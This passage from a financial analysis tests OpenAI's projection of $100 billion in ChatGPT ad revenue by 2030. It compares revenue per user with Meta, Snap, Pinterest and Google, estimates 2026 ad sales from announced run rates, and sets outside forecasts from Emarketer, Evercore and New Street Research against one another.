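| 26% | Reddit, fourth quarter of 2025 | $141 | 2.5 |
| 50% | Illustration | $73 | 1.3 |
| 61% | The share that turns $36.36 into OpenAI's reported $60 | $60 | 1.07 |
| 69% | Facebook's daily share of monthly users, December 2023 | $53 | 0.9 |

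If about 65% of ChatGPT's weekly users came on a given day, OpenAI would need to earn as much per daily user as Meta did in 2025. Among these platforms, only Reddit has a published ratio of daily to weekly users, and its 26% is probably too low for ChatGPT. About 58% of Reddit's daily visitors aren't logged in, and many of them probably follow a search result to one page and leave. Snap's daily users are half of its monthly users, and so more than half of its weekly users. ChatGPT may be closer to Snap than to Reddit, though people have less reason to check an assistant every day than to check messages from friends.

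Meta's revenue can also be estimated per weekly user. For December 2023, Meta reported 3.19 billion daily and 3.98 billion monthly users across its apps, a ratio of 80%. If that ratio still holds, Meta's 2025 revenue per weekly user was between about $45, its revenue per monthly user, and $56, its revenue per daily user. OpenAI's $36.36 is 65% to 81% of that.

Comparing OpenAI's target of $36 per weekly user with Meta's $57 per daily user makes the target look easier than it is, because it ignores how often people come back. This is probably the most common mistake in judging the projection. Meta earned about 15 cents for each day that a person used its apps. If half of ChatGPT's weekly users came on a given day, OpenAI would need 20 cents for each day that a person used ChatGPT.

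Meta and OpenAI also count users differently. Meta estimates how many people visited at least one of its apps, while OpenAI counts accounts and browsers, so it can count one person more than once. If a tenth of OpenAI's users were duplicates, $36 per counted user would be $40 per person.

### Why location matters

Advertisers pay far more to reach people in rich countries than elsewhere. Meta last published Facebook's revenue per user by region for the fourth quarter of 2023. Snap and Pinterest still publish regional figures.

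| Region | Facebook, per monthly user, one quarter | Snap, per daily user, 2025 (calculated) | Pinterest, per monthly user, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada (North America for Snap) | $68.44 | $36.82 | $30.84 |
| Europe | $23.14 | $11.37 | $5.12 |
| Asia-Pacific | $5.52 | Included below | Included below |
| Rest of the world | $4.50 | $4.48 | $0.83 |

Facebook's revenue per user was 15 times as high in the US and Canada as in the region where it was lowest. The ratio was 8 for Snap and 37 for Pinterest. The dollar amounts aren't comparable across columns, because Facebook's cover three months and Snap's are per daily user.

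As a platform grows in poorer markets, its average revenue per user can stall even while it earns more per user in every region. In 2025, Pinterest's revenue per user rose by 6% in the US and Canada, 21% in Europe and 40% elsewhere. Its worldwide average rose by only 4% because user numbers grew fastest in that last group, where each user brings in 83 cents a year. In the annual report that InvestSkill quotes, Meta similarly attributed part of the downward pressure on its ad prices to showing more ads in places where they sell for less.

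Another 100 million users at $10 each would bring OpenAI $1 billion even if they lowered its average revenue per user, so a falling average isn't necessarily bad. But an average based on today's users is too high for the users OpenAI expects to add.

### Seufert's regional model

In Mobile Dev Memo, Eric Seufert worked out how much revenue per user OpenAI would need in each region to reach $100 billion. He assumed that 10% of the 2.75 billion weekly users would be in the US and Canada, 20% in Europe, 42% in Asia-Pacific and 28% elsewhere. He set the revenue per user in each region in proportion to his rough estimates of Meta's.

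The same method can be applied to the published regional figures, such as Facebook's, by multiplying each region's revenue per user by its share of ChatGPT's users and adding the results.

(0.10 × $68.44) + (0.20 × $23.14) + (0.42 × $5.52) + (0.28 × $4.50) = $15.05

OpenAI needs to average $36.36 per user for the year, which is 2.416 times $15.05, so each regional figure has to be multiplied by 2.416. Repeating the calculation with Snap's and Pinterest's figures shows how much the result depends on the choice of platform.

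| Regional pattern | US and Canada | Europe | Asia-Pacific | Elsewhere | Share of revenue from the US and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's | $165 | $56 | $13 | $11 | 45% |
| Snap's | $147 | $45 | $18 | $18 | 40% |
| Pinterest's | $239 | $40 | $6 | $6 | 66% |

These amounts are all calculated figures for revenue per weekly user over the whole of 2030. In all three patterns, a tenth of the users would supply at least 40% of the revenue. The $165 is about $41 a quarter, well below the $68 per user that Facebook earned in the US and Canada in the last quarter of 2023, though that was a holiday quarter and advertisers spend less in the other three.

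Seufert used the reported $60 per user as the worldwide average. If revenue per user varied by region as it does at Facebook, that average would require $273 in the US and Canada, $92 in Europe, $22 in Asia-Pacific and $18 elsewhere. Across 2.75 billion users, it would bring in $165 billion instead of $100 billion.

His split of users by region is probably the weakest part of the model. He assumes 275 million weekly users in the US and Canada, about 70% of the population, and 550 million in Europe. In late 2023, nearly twenty years after it launched, Facebook had 272 million monthly users in the US and Canada and 408 million in Europe. ChatGPT would need about as many weekly users in the US and Canada as Facebook had monthly users, and about a third more in Europe.

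About 9% of Facebook's users at the time were in the US and Canada, 13% in Europe, 45% in Asia-Pacific and 33% elsewhere. If ChatGPT's users were distributed the same way and revenue per user in each region matched the first row of the table, the average would fall from $36 to about $32. OpenAI's ad revenue would then be $87 billion, 13% short of the forecast, even with 2.75 billion users.

### An estimate from search queries

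Another way to estimate revenue per user is to compare query volumes. In the interview Schwartz quoted, OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT handles roughly one-fifth as many "search-like queries" as Google handles queries. If each were worth as much to advertisers as a Google search, ChatGPT could earn about a fifth of Google's search revenue.

1. **Google's search revenue.** It was $63.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Otto (2026), in *Alphabet and Amazon earnings review and outlook*, or 77% of all Google's ad revenue that quarter. The same share of the year's $294.7 billion is about $226 billion.
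2. **ChatGPT's equivalent.** One-fifth of $226 billion is about $45 billion a year.
3. **Revenue per user.** Divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about $38 each.
4. **At OpenAI's target.** With 2.75 billion users who search as often as today's, revenue would be about $104 billion.

The result is close to OpenAI's projection, but mostly by chance. The number of queries cancels out of the calculation, so the result depends on the assumption that the two kinds of query earn the same. At half of Google's rate, the 2030 total would be $52 billion. ChatGPT's ad sales in early December were running at an annualized $3 billion, about 7% of the $45 billion. Part of the gap is due to OpenAI having sold ads for less than a year, so it doesn't measure what the queries could eventually earn.

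Fry's ratio is hard to check. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two volumes, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, reported that the figure counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data differ from it. Several things remain unclear:

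- **What triggers a search.** ChatGPT decides for itself when to look something up. If OpenAI made it search the web more readily, the count would rise even if people asked exactly the same questions. And a question about running shoes that ChatGPT answers without searching might not count, although a shoe company would gladly advertise beside it.
- **Which Google queries are included.** Google also handles searches for images, places and videos, as well as questions in AI Mode. Leaving some of these out would make ChatGPT's share look larger.
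- **Who asks the questions.** Subscribers on plans without ads may account for a large part of the total, because people who pay tend to use a product more. Their questions bring in no ad revenue.
- **Where they ask them.** A fifth of Google's queries would earn a fifth of its revenue only if they came from the same mix of countries.

The comparison also treats a query as the same unit of activity on both services. Someone shopping on Google may run five short searches, each with a chance to show ads, while a ChatGPT user may write one long question. That would make each ChatGPT query more valuable. But each could be less valuable if the ChatGPT user asks five follow-up questions about one purchase.

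### Whether ChatGPT's users are worth more to advertisers

OpenAI could charge a high price for ads because people tell ChatGPT what they want. A search for "dishwasher" reveals little about the buyer, while someone who asks for a quiet one that costs under $600 and fits a 45-centimeter gap is nearly ready to buy. An ad that matches the request should lead to more sales, so advertisers would pay more for it.

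The 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that only about 2.1% of ChatGPT messages were about products to buy. Writing, practical advice and looking up facts were far more common. At the 2.5 billion messages a day reported in the study, 2.1% works out to about 53 million a day, or about 27 a year for each of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

To earn $36 a year from those 27 messages alone, OpenAI would need about $1.33 from each. Google has said it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so it earns at most 4.5 cents from an average search. If one product question in twenty led to a click on an ad, an advertiser would have to pay nearly $27 for that click. Some businesses, such as law firms and insurers, pay that much, but a shop selling dishwashers could not.

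The 2.1% is too low as a measure of what OpenAI could sell. People who ask for a week's itinerary in Portugal or help with a leaking boiler may well spend money, even though they aren't asking about a product. The data are also from 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI had put much effort into shopping. OpenAI says people increasingly use ChatGPT for up-to-date information on subjects that include products, according to Free Press Journal. Most Google searches aren't commercial either. Google's average is high because a minority of searches earn a lot, so ChatGPT doesn't need most of its questions to be commercial.

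It is less certain that those questions will go to ChatGPT, since 95% of its users still use Google, according to an estimate by the traffic analysis firm Similarweb reported in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026). A research paper described in *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* (Southern, 2026) linked wider access to ChatGPT's search feature to a 9% fall in traditional searches. Together, these findings suggest that much of people's ChatGPT use adds to their Google searches rather than replacing them. If someone asks ChatGPT to explain a mortgage and then uses Google to find a lender, Google shows the more valuable ad.

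Pinterest is evidence that commercial intent alone doesn't produce high revenue per user. People use it to plan kitchens, weddings and wardrobes, and its chief executive, Bill Ready, spoke of its "valuable commercial intent" when he announced the 2025 results. Pinterest handles more than 80 billion searches a month, but even if all its revenue came from them, it would earn less than half a cent per search (calculated), around a tenth of what Google earns per search. Ready said the company was overhauling its sales operation so that revenue would better reflect that intent.

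Meta's users, by contrast, mostly scroll through posts and videos without saying what they want, so Meta predicts from their past behavior which ads will lead them to buy something. Seufert considers this kind of prediction OpenAI's main opportunity to earn more per user. Meta and Google let advertisers pay for results, such as a purchase or an app download, and their systems look for the people most likely to produce those results. Charging by the number of times an ad is shown, as OpenAI did at first, can reach many people but doesn't raise revenue per user in the same way. Seufert thinks OpenAI needs both a system like Meta's and an ad format that works about as well, and that building the two quickly is "no trivial task".

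Meta also shows a great many ads. Its ad revenue grew 22% in 2025 because it showed 12% more ads than the year before and charged 9% more for each. A feed has room for an ad every few posts, while a conversation with ChatGPT has less, and people may mind an ad more when they are asking for advice they want to trust. OpenAI can probably charge more than Meta for an ad beside a shopping question, but it will have far fewer of those to sell. The fact that users tell ChatGPT what they want is a good reason to expect a high price for some ads, but a much weaker reason to expect $36 for every user.

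### The size of the advertising market

The $100 billion in ad revenue that OpenAI projects for 2030 is about half of Meta's ad revenue in 2025 and about a third of Google's. OpenAI would add $47 billion in 2030 alone, compared with the $35.5 billion Meta added in 2025 (calculated).

Estimates of worldwide advertising spending in 2025 ranged from about $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion, depending on what the forecaster counted. The table starts from $1.1 trillion and applies three illustrative growth rates.

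| Growth in world ad spending per year | Market in 2030 (calculated) | $100 billion as a share of the market (calculated) | $100 billion as a share of the growth since 2025 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1.34 trillion | 7.5% | 42% |
| 6% | $1.47 trillion | 6.8% | 27% |
| 8% | $1.62 trillion | 6.2% | 19% |

Nearly all of OpenAI's revenue would be new, so the last column is a better measure of the difficulty than its market share of around 7%, which is modest next to Meta's 18% in 2025. At 6% growth, OpenAI would have to collect an amount equal to more than a quarter of all the advertising money added worldwide over five years, while Google, Meta and Amazon compete for the same budgets.

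Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, argued that Google and Facebook had an easier start than OpenAI. Less than 5% of marketing budgets went to digital ads in 2001, soon after Google launched its ad platform, and 6% in 2006, when Facebook introduced its news feed. Both companies then grew as advertisers moved money out of newspapers and television. Digital ads now take more than 70% of spending. Google and Meta have over half of that, and the share rises to 63% with Amazon and Apple included.

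OpenAI could still take part of the remaining 30% or so, and some of its revenue may come from small businesses that never bought ads before. But most of its revenue would probably have to come from budgets that now go to Google and Meta, or that those companies expect to win.

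## Ad sales in 2026 and outside forecasts

OpenAI will probably earn between $700 million and $800 million from ads in 2026, about 30% of the $2.5 billion it projected. That range is an estimate, because the company has announced only run rates. By mid-November it was selling ads at a pace of about $2 billion a year, so it would earn more than twice as much in 2027 as in 2026 even if sales stopped growing.

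### Ad sales since February

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9. It first sold them through its own staff, agencies and partners, and more than 600 advertisers ran campaigns in the first six weeks, according to cafetechinenglish. In May it opened Ads Manager, which lets businesses buy ads themselves. Axios expected the tool to matter most to smaller businesses that can't afford to leave all their ad buying to an agency. By the end of August, OpenAI reported tens of thousands of advertisers and described small and medium-sized businesses as a "material share" of the business.

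| Date | Annualized run rate | Sales per day at that rate (calculated) | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | $0.3 million | OpenAI |
| August 31 | $1 billion | $2.7 million | OpenAI |
| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion | $5.5 million | Sarah Friar |
| November 30 (Cyber Monday) | $3 billion | $8.2 million | Sarah Friar |

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the last two figures at an Axios summit in early December. iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026) has the fullest account of her remarks. She explained that the $3 billion scales up sales from Cyber Monday alone. She called the day exceptional and thought it too early to know whether sales would stay at that level. Reports that put the business at $3 billion "after" Cyber Monday make one day's sales sound like a lasting pace. Sales that day were about $2.7 million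 higher than on an ordinary day in November.

The $2 billion figure is a better measure of the business. Friar said the rate rose from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month, so the $2 billion figure dates from November.

### Turning run rates into a year's sales

A run rate describes one moment, so a yearly total has to come from adding up the stretches between the announcements:

1. Give each run rate a date. The estimate here uses March 23 (six weeks after launch), August 31 and November 15.
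2. Average the rates at the start and end of each stretch.
3. Multiply that average by the number of days in the stretch and divide by 365.
4. Add the results.

From March 23 to August 31, for example, the annualized rate rose from $0.1 billion to $1 billion. The average of those two rates is $0.55 billion, which comes to $243 million over 161 days.

This method assumes that sales rose by the same amount every day. A new business more often grows by a percentage, with most of the increase near the end. The average rate is then (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start), where ln is the natural logarithm. For the same 161 days, that rate is $0.39 billion a year, which lowers the sales estimate to $172 million.

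| Stretch of 2026 | Days | Run rate | Sales, steady daily increase (calculated) | Sales, steady percentage growth (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 23 | 42 | $0 to $0.1 billion | $6 million | $6 million |
| March 23 to August 31 | 161 | $0.1 billion to $1 billion | $243 million | $172 million |
| August 31 to November 15 | 76 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $312 million | $300 million |
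| November 15 to December 31 | 46 | $2 billion throughout | $252 million | $252 million |
| **Total** | **325** | | **$813 million** | **$730 million** |

Percentage growth can't start from zero, so both columns use the simple average for the first stretch.

Nearly all of the difference between the two totals comes from the spring and summer, when OpenAI announced no run rate for five months. The lower total is probably more accurate. Ads had reached only seven countries by late June but more than 40 by the end of August, so most of the growth probably came near the end of those five months. The last row matters less than it might seem. If OpenAI kept selling at Cyber Monday's pace through December, it would earn another $85 million, for a total of between $815 million and $900 million. To reach $2.5 billion, it would have to sell more than seven times its Cyber Monday amount every day in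 December.

Averaging the first and last run rates, $0.1 billion and $3 billion, gives $1.55 billion, about twice the better estimate. The result is too high because averaging this way assumes that sales rose steadily to the rate reached on a single day in November, when they actually stayed low for a long time.

AdClarity, which estimates advertisers' spending, put spending on ChatGPT ads in October at $70.7 million, iProUP reports. The estimate above implies about $130 million for that month. AdClarity's figure corresponds to an annual rate of $832 million, less than the rate OpenAI had announced in August. It most likely misses some countries or advertisers, and iProUP cautions that it does not represent OpenAI's worldwide revenue. But it is the only one of these figures that doesn't come from OpenAI, and it suggests that the yearly total is more likely to be too high than too low.

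OpenAI projected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, according to EconoTimes. Ads would supply about 2% of that instead of the planned 7%, by this report's calculation.

### Revenue per user and the target for 2027

At November's annual pace of $2 billion, OpenAI's ad sales came to about $1.67 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users (calculated). That is about half the $3.50 per user OpenAI projected for 2026, but the projection appears to cover only about 63% of weekly users. Counting the same share of today's users gives $2.65, about a quarter below the projection.

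Even that comparison favors OpenAI, because it measures the pace of a good month late in the year against a target for the whole year. ChatGPT averaged roughly 1.03 billion weekly users over 2026. OpenAI's estimated sales were between 71 and 79 cents per weekly user, compared with the $2.43 needed to reach $2.5 billion.

Whether OpenAI can catch up in 2027 depends on how fast it is selling ads at the end of 2026. To grow at a steady rate from $2.5 billion in 2026 to $11 billion in 2027, it would need to be selling about $5 billion a year when 2027 begins. In November, its pace was about 40% of that.

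OpenAI would therefore need faster growth than it planned. If sales start 2027 at an annual pace of $2 billion and grow by the same percentage each month, they must grow 26% a month, reaching about $33 billion a year by December. Starting from $3 billion lowers the required rate to 20% a month. Sales grew faster than either rate between the end of August and the middle of November, at about 32% a month. But OpenAI was expanding ads to dozens of countries in those months, and it will soon have few large ones left to add.

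User growth can account for only a little of the increase. If ChatGPT averages about 1.37 billion weekly users in 2027, $11 billion would be about $8 per user, nearly five times the November figure.

### What raises revenue per user

The simplest way to earn more per weekly user is to show ads in more countries. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, traces the expansion from the United States alone in April to 63 listed countries by September 24. OpenAI gave the count as "over 40" on August 31, and iProUP put it at 89 by December. EconoTimes dates the 89 countries to August, but that conflicts with OpenAI's announcement, so EconoTimes probably attached a later count to an earlier date.

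The number of countries where ChatGPT shows ads is a poor measure of ad revenue. Launching ads in India reaches far more people than launching them in New Zealand, but may bring in less revenue per person. OpenAI says that advertisers outside the United States account for a growing share of ad sales. Part of that growth comes from introducing ads to people who already used ChatGPT, which OpenAI can do only once in each country.

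Within a country, revenue depends on how many users see ads and how often. An eligible user may still see few ads, because OpenAI picks ads to fit the conversation. For example, few ads are relevant to someone who mainly asks for help with algebra. OpenAI can show ads in more kinds of conversation, but the additional ads will tend to be less relevant. Cafetechinenglish described this conflict in April, when OpenAI was trying to improve relevance and widen coverage at the same time.

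Stan (2026) reported in late June, in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, that OpenAI's CPM had dropped from $60 to $25 within weeks. At $25, OpenAI has to show 2.4 times as many ads to earn the same money. The lower price isn't necessarily a bad sign, since OpenAI can't sell to small businesses at the price it charged a few large brands during a test. But if it cut the price because the early ads worked poorly, the $60 CPM is a poor guide to what it can charge later.

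If OpenAI earned the lower price of $25 per thousand showings in November, its $1.67 per weekly user came from about 67 ads a year, or slightly more than one a week. Earning $36 per user at the same price would take about 28 ads a week, or four a day. Users might accept that many, but they would notice the change. OpenAI could also reach $36 by combining changes, for instance by showing ads to 20% more of its users, showing each of them nine times as many and doubling the price.

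OpenAI no longer sells mainly by the showing. By the end of August most campaigns paid by the click or used bidding that aims for a result, such as a purchase. For ads that charge by the click, the equivalent CPM is:

**CPM = 1,000 × share of showings clicked × price per click**

Some early advertisers had fewer than 1% of their ads clicked, according to an Adweek report relayed by cafetechinenglish. At a click rate of 0.8% and an illustrative price of $3 a click, OpenAI would earn $24 per thousand showings. To earn $60, it would have to charge $7.50 a click or raise the click rate to 2%. Charging per click shifts the loss on an irrelevant ad from the advertiser to OpenAI, which gives OpenAI a reason to make ads more relevant.

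OpenAI chooses ChatGPT's ads by auction. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what a person wants from several turns of conversation before advertisers' bids compete for the space. An auction needs many bidders to produce high prices. If only one hotel wants to appear beside a question about Lisbon, it can win with a low bid.

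According to OpenAI's figures, more than 100,000 advertisers have now used the service. At a pace of $2 billion a year, they spend an average of at most $20,000 each, compared with an annual rate of about $167,000 each for the first 600 (calculated). The new advertisers are much smaller, and some of the 100,000 may have tried one campaign and left. The new advertisers are valuable to OpenAI partly because they compete for ads on subjects that no large brand cares about.

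Advertisers also need to know what results their ads produce. OpenAI offers a pixel, a piece of code that reports what visitors do on an advertiser's website, and a Conversions API, which sends similar information from the advertiser's own servers. Both let OpenAI learn which ads lead to sales and look for more people likely to buy. Eric Seufert, the Mobile Dev Memo analyst, considers this kind of system necessary for revenue per user to reach Meta's level. OpenAI now has the basic parts, but the system needs a great many recorded purchases before it can predict well.

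### What advertisers have gained

Advertisers' results matter more for 2030 than how many have signed up, because businesses that lose money on ads eventually stop buying them. In August OpenAI cited an online retailer that made sales worth three times its spending on ChatGPT ads over 28 days. One of OpenAI's technology partners found that more than 80% of the visitors its ads attracted were new customers.

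A retailer can still lose money on an ad that returns three times its cost in sales. If the retailer keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, $3 of sales leaves it with 90 cents, less than the dollar it spent on the ad. It would need to keep more than a third of each sale to profit. Some buyers might also have bought without the ad, while others may buy again later. OpenAI chose both examples, so they show that good results are possible but not how common they are.

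But agencies had complained on LinkedIn a few days before OpenAI's announcement that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). People who post complaints are no more typical than a company's best customers. Both accounts can be true, because a new ad system may work well for an online shop with thousands of measured sales and badly for a business that sells through dealers.

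The rise in sales after August suggests either that enough advertisers were satisfied to keep spending or that new ones arrived faster than disappointed ones left. Companies often set aside a small budget to try a new platform, and with over 100,000 advertisers, those trials could make up a large part of $2 billion. The share of advertisers who increase their spending in a second year would show which explanation is right, but no advertiser has reached a second year yet.

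### Whether ads drive people away

OpenAI has to more than double its audience while showing people far more ads, which Seufert warned could drive some of them away.

OpenAI said on August 31 that its own measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had stayed strong as it expanded ads worldwide, but it gave no numbers. It opened self-service ad buying across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa that same day, so the statement does not cover the expansion since then.

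Emarketer's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of consumers agreed that ads reduce their trust in AI answers and 24% disagreed. But in a Forrester survey it also cites, 83% of online adults said they would keep using free AI services that introduced ads, and 6% said they would switch to a paid version without them.

Many people evidently expect to keep using something they trust less, as they do with search engines and social media. Lower trust could still reduce OpenAI's revenue even if users stay, since someone who doubts ChatGPT's advice about a mattress may check it on Google and buy there.

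The 6% who would pay don't threaten OpenAI's finances, because even Go, which carries ads, costs $96 a year in the United States, far more than the projected ad revenue of $36 a user by 2030. The 11% who would neither stay nor pay matter more. If OpenAI lost 11% of its projected 2.75 billion users, it would have to earn about $41 from each remaining user to reach $100 billion (calculated).

People are often wrong about what they will do, and these respondents were answering a question about ads in general. Emarketer warned that even people who don't mind ads in a chatbot could lose trust if there are too many or if they seem too personal. ChatGPT users see only about one ad a week, so OpenAI has hardly tested this.

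ChatGPT's user count is also weak evidence of how ads affect growth. It rose by about 200 million in August and September, while OpenAI was still opening countries to ads. The company has reported 1.2 billion ever since, but the figures are rounded, so it's unclear whether growth has stopped, let alone whether it stopped because of ads.

Small monthly losses would not show up in OpenAI's rounded user counts but would still matter by 2030. If ads made an additional 1% of users leave each month, ChatGPT would lose 12 million people in the first month, too few to change a count rounded to the nearest 100 million. After four years, 62% of the original users would remain, and OpenAI would have to replace the rest before its audience could grow.

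OpenAI could measure how ads affect weekly use by keeping them away from a random group of users for a year and comparing the share of each group that still comes back every week. A test of a few weeks would be too short, because people rarely abandon a familiar product over one irritating ad.

OpenAI may have begun to favor revenue over user growth. In the December memo that made user numbers less central, Greg Brockman also told employees to prioritize work that brings in money soon, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, connects the change to the stock market listing planned for 2027. One person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that OpenAI still intends to add weekly users, but a team choosing between more ads now and more users later would probably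 read the memo as favoring the ads.

Friar has named trust and making money from users as investors' two main concerns, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). She was optimistic about earning revenue from the many people who don't pay, but her comments about trust were mostly about holding back models that are not ready for release, rather than whether people will believe an assistant that carries ads.

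### Outside forecasts

Forecasts of OpenAI's ad revenue differ by a factor of almost twenty. The lowest came from the research firm Emarketer in July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026). Emarketer thought OpenAI could fall 90% short of its 2026 target, which implies sales of about $250 million. It expected AI companies to earn a combined $1 billion from such ads in 2026 and $5.41 billion in 2030.

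OpenAI has already sold much more than that. On the estimate above, it passed $250 million between the end of August and late September and will finish the year with about three times as much. Emarketer was right that OpenAI would miss its target, but OpenAI will fall short by about 70%, not 90%. In July, OpenAI had not yet started selling ads in most of the countries where it now sells them, so a forecast based on sales at the time would have been too low.

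Emarketer's forecast of $5.41 billion for 2030 looks even less likely. In November 2026, OpenAI alone was selling ads at 37% of that pace. Spread over 2.75 billion users, the forecast comes to $1.97 each, barely more than OpenAI earns per user today. It could be right only if ad sales stall soon or Emarketer defines AI advertising much more narrowly than OpenAI does. Emarketer must already exclude most ads beside ordinary search results, since Google earns over $200 billion a year from search. Its analysts did not rule out $100 billion, but thought it would require advertisers to abandon search engines and social media for chatbots, and OpenAI to beat its chatbot rivals.

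Eleven days before TechSpot's article, MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) covered the most optimistic forecast. New Street Research, which advises investors, ended a series on possible futures for OpenAI's ads by projecting more than $100 billion in less than four years, which is at least as ambitious as OpenAI's own schedule. The projection could still prove right, but OpenAI has started from a much lower base than its plan assumed, so reaching $100 billion in that time would now require faster growth than OpenAI originally expected.

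The investment bank Evercore ISI forecast $25 billion in ad revenue by 2030, a quarter of OpenAI's figure. The newsletter writers Borow and Druger put the realistic maximum at $60 billion to $75 billion with 1.5 billion weekly users.

The table compares these forecasts by the growth each would need from the November pace of $2 billion a year. Revenue for all of 2030 counts as the annual pace in the middle of that year, about 3.6 years after November.

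| Forecast for 2030 | Ad revenue | Growth needed per year (calculated) | Revenue per user with 2.75 billion users (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emarketer, all AI companies | $5.41 billion | 32% | $2 |
| Evercore ISI | $25 billion | 101% | $9 |
| Borow and Druger, upper limit | $60–75 billion | 156–172% | $22–27 |
| OpenAI | $100 billion | 195% | $36 |
| New Street Research | More than $100 billion | More than 195% | More than $36 |

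OpenAI's ad sales would have to double every year to meet Evercore's forecast and almost triple every year to meet OpenAI's own. Sales grew faster than either rate in 2026, but from almost nothing. Evercore's forecast also requires only about a quarter of the revenue per user that OpenAI projects, so OpenAI could meet that forecast even if its audience fell far short of its projection. With 2 billion weekly users, OpenAI would need $12.50 from each.

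Of the outside forecasts, HSBC's bears most directly on user numbers. In November 2025 it forecast that ChatGPT would grow from about 800 million users to 3 billion by 2030, slightly more than the 2.75 billion OpenAI later gave investors. At a constant growth rate, ChatGPT would have reached about 1.05 billion users by November 2026, and it had 1.2 billion. It had been slightly behind that path until the burst of growth in August and September. HSBC's forecast suggests that 2.75 billion is not an outlandish assumption, though the bank and OpenAI may have relied on the same early user counts and growth curves.

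OpenAI has not publicly replaced the April projection, and iProUP was still reporting the same $2.5 billion and $100 billion in December. The company's latest public comment, in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), was that the ad business is "scaling rapidly". OpenAI was responding to the report that its company-wide annualized revenue was 20% below target, a gap of about $12.5 billion. If OpenAI had planned for ads to reach an annual pace of $5 billion by then, they would account for about a quarter of the gap.

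Applying the 40-fold growth OpenAI originally expected to its estimated 2026 sales of $730 million to $813 million gives $29 billion to $33 billion in 2030, not far above Evercore's figure. That may be too low, because most of the 2026 sales came in the last few months of the year, and by November OpenAI was selling at well over twice its average pace for the year. It may also be too high, because the original forecast assumed extraordinary growth for four years in a row.
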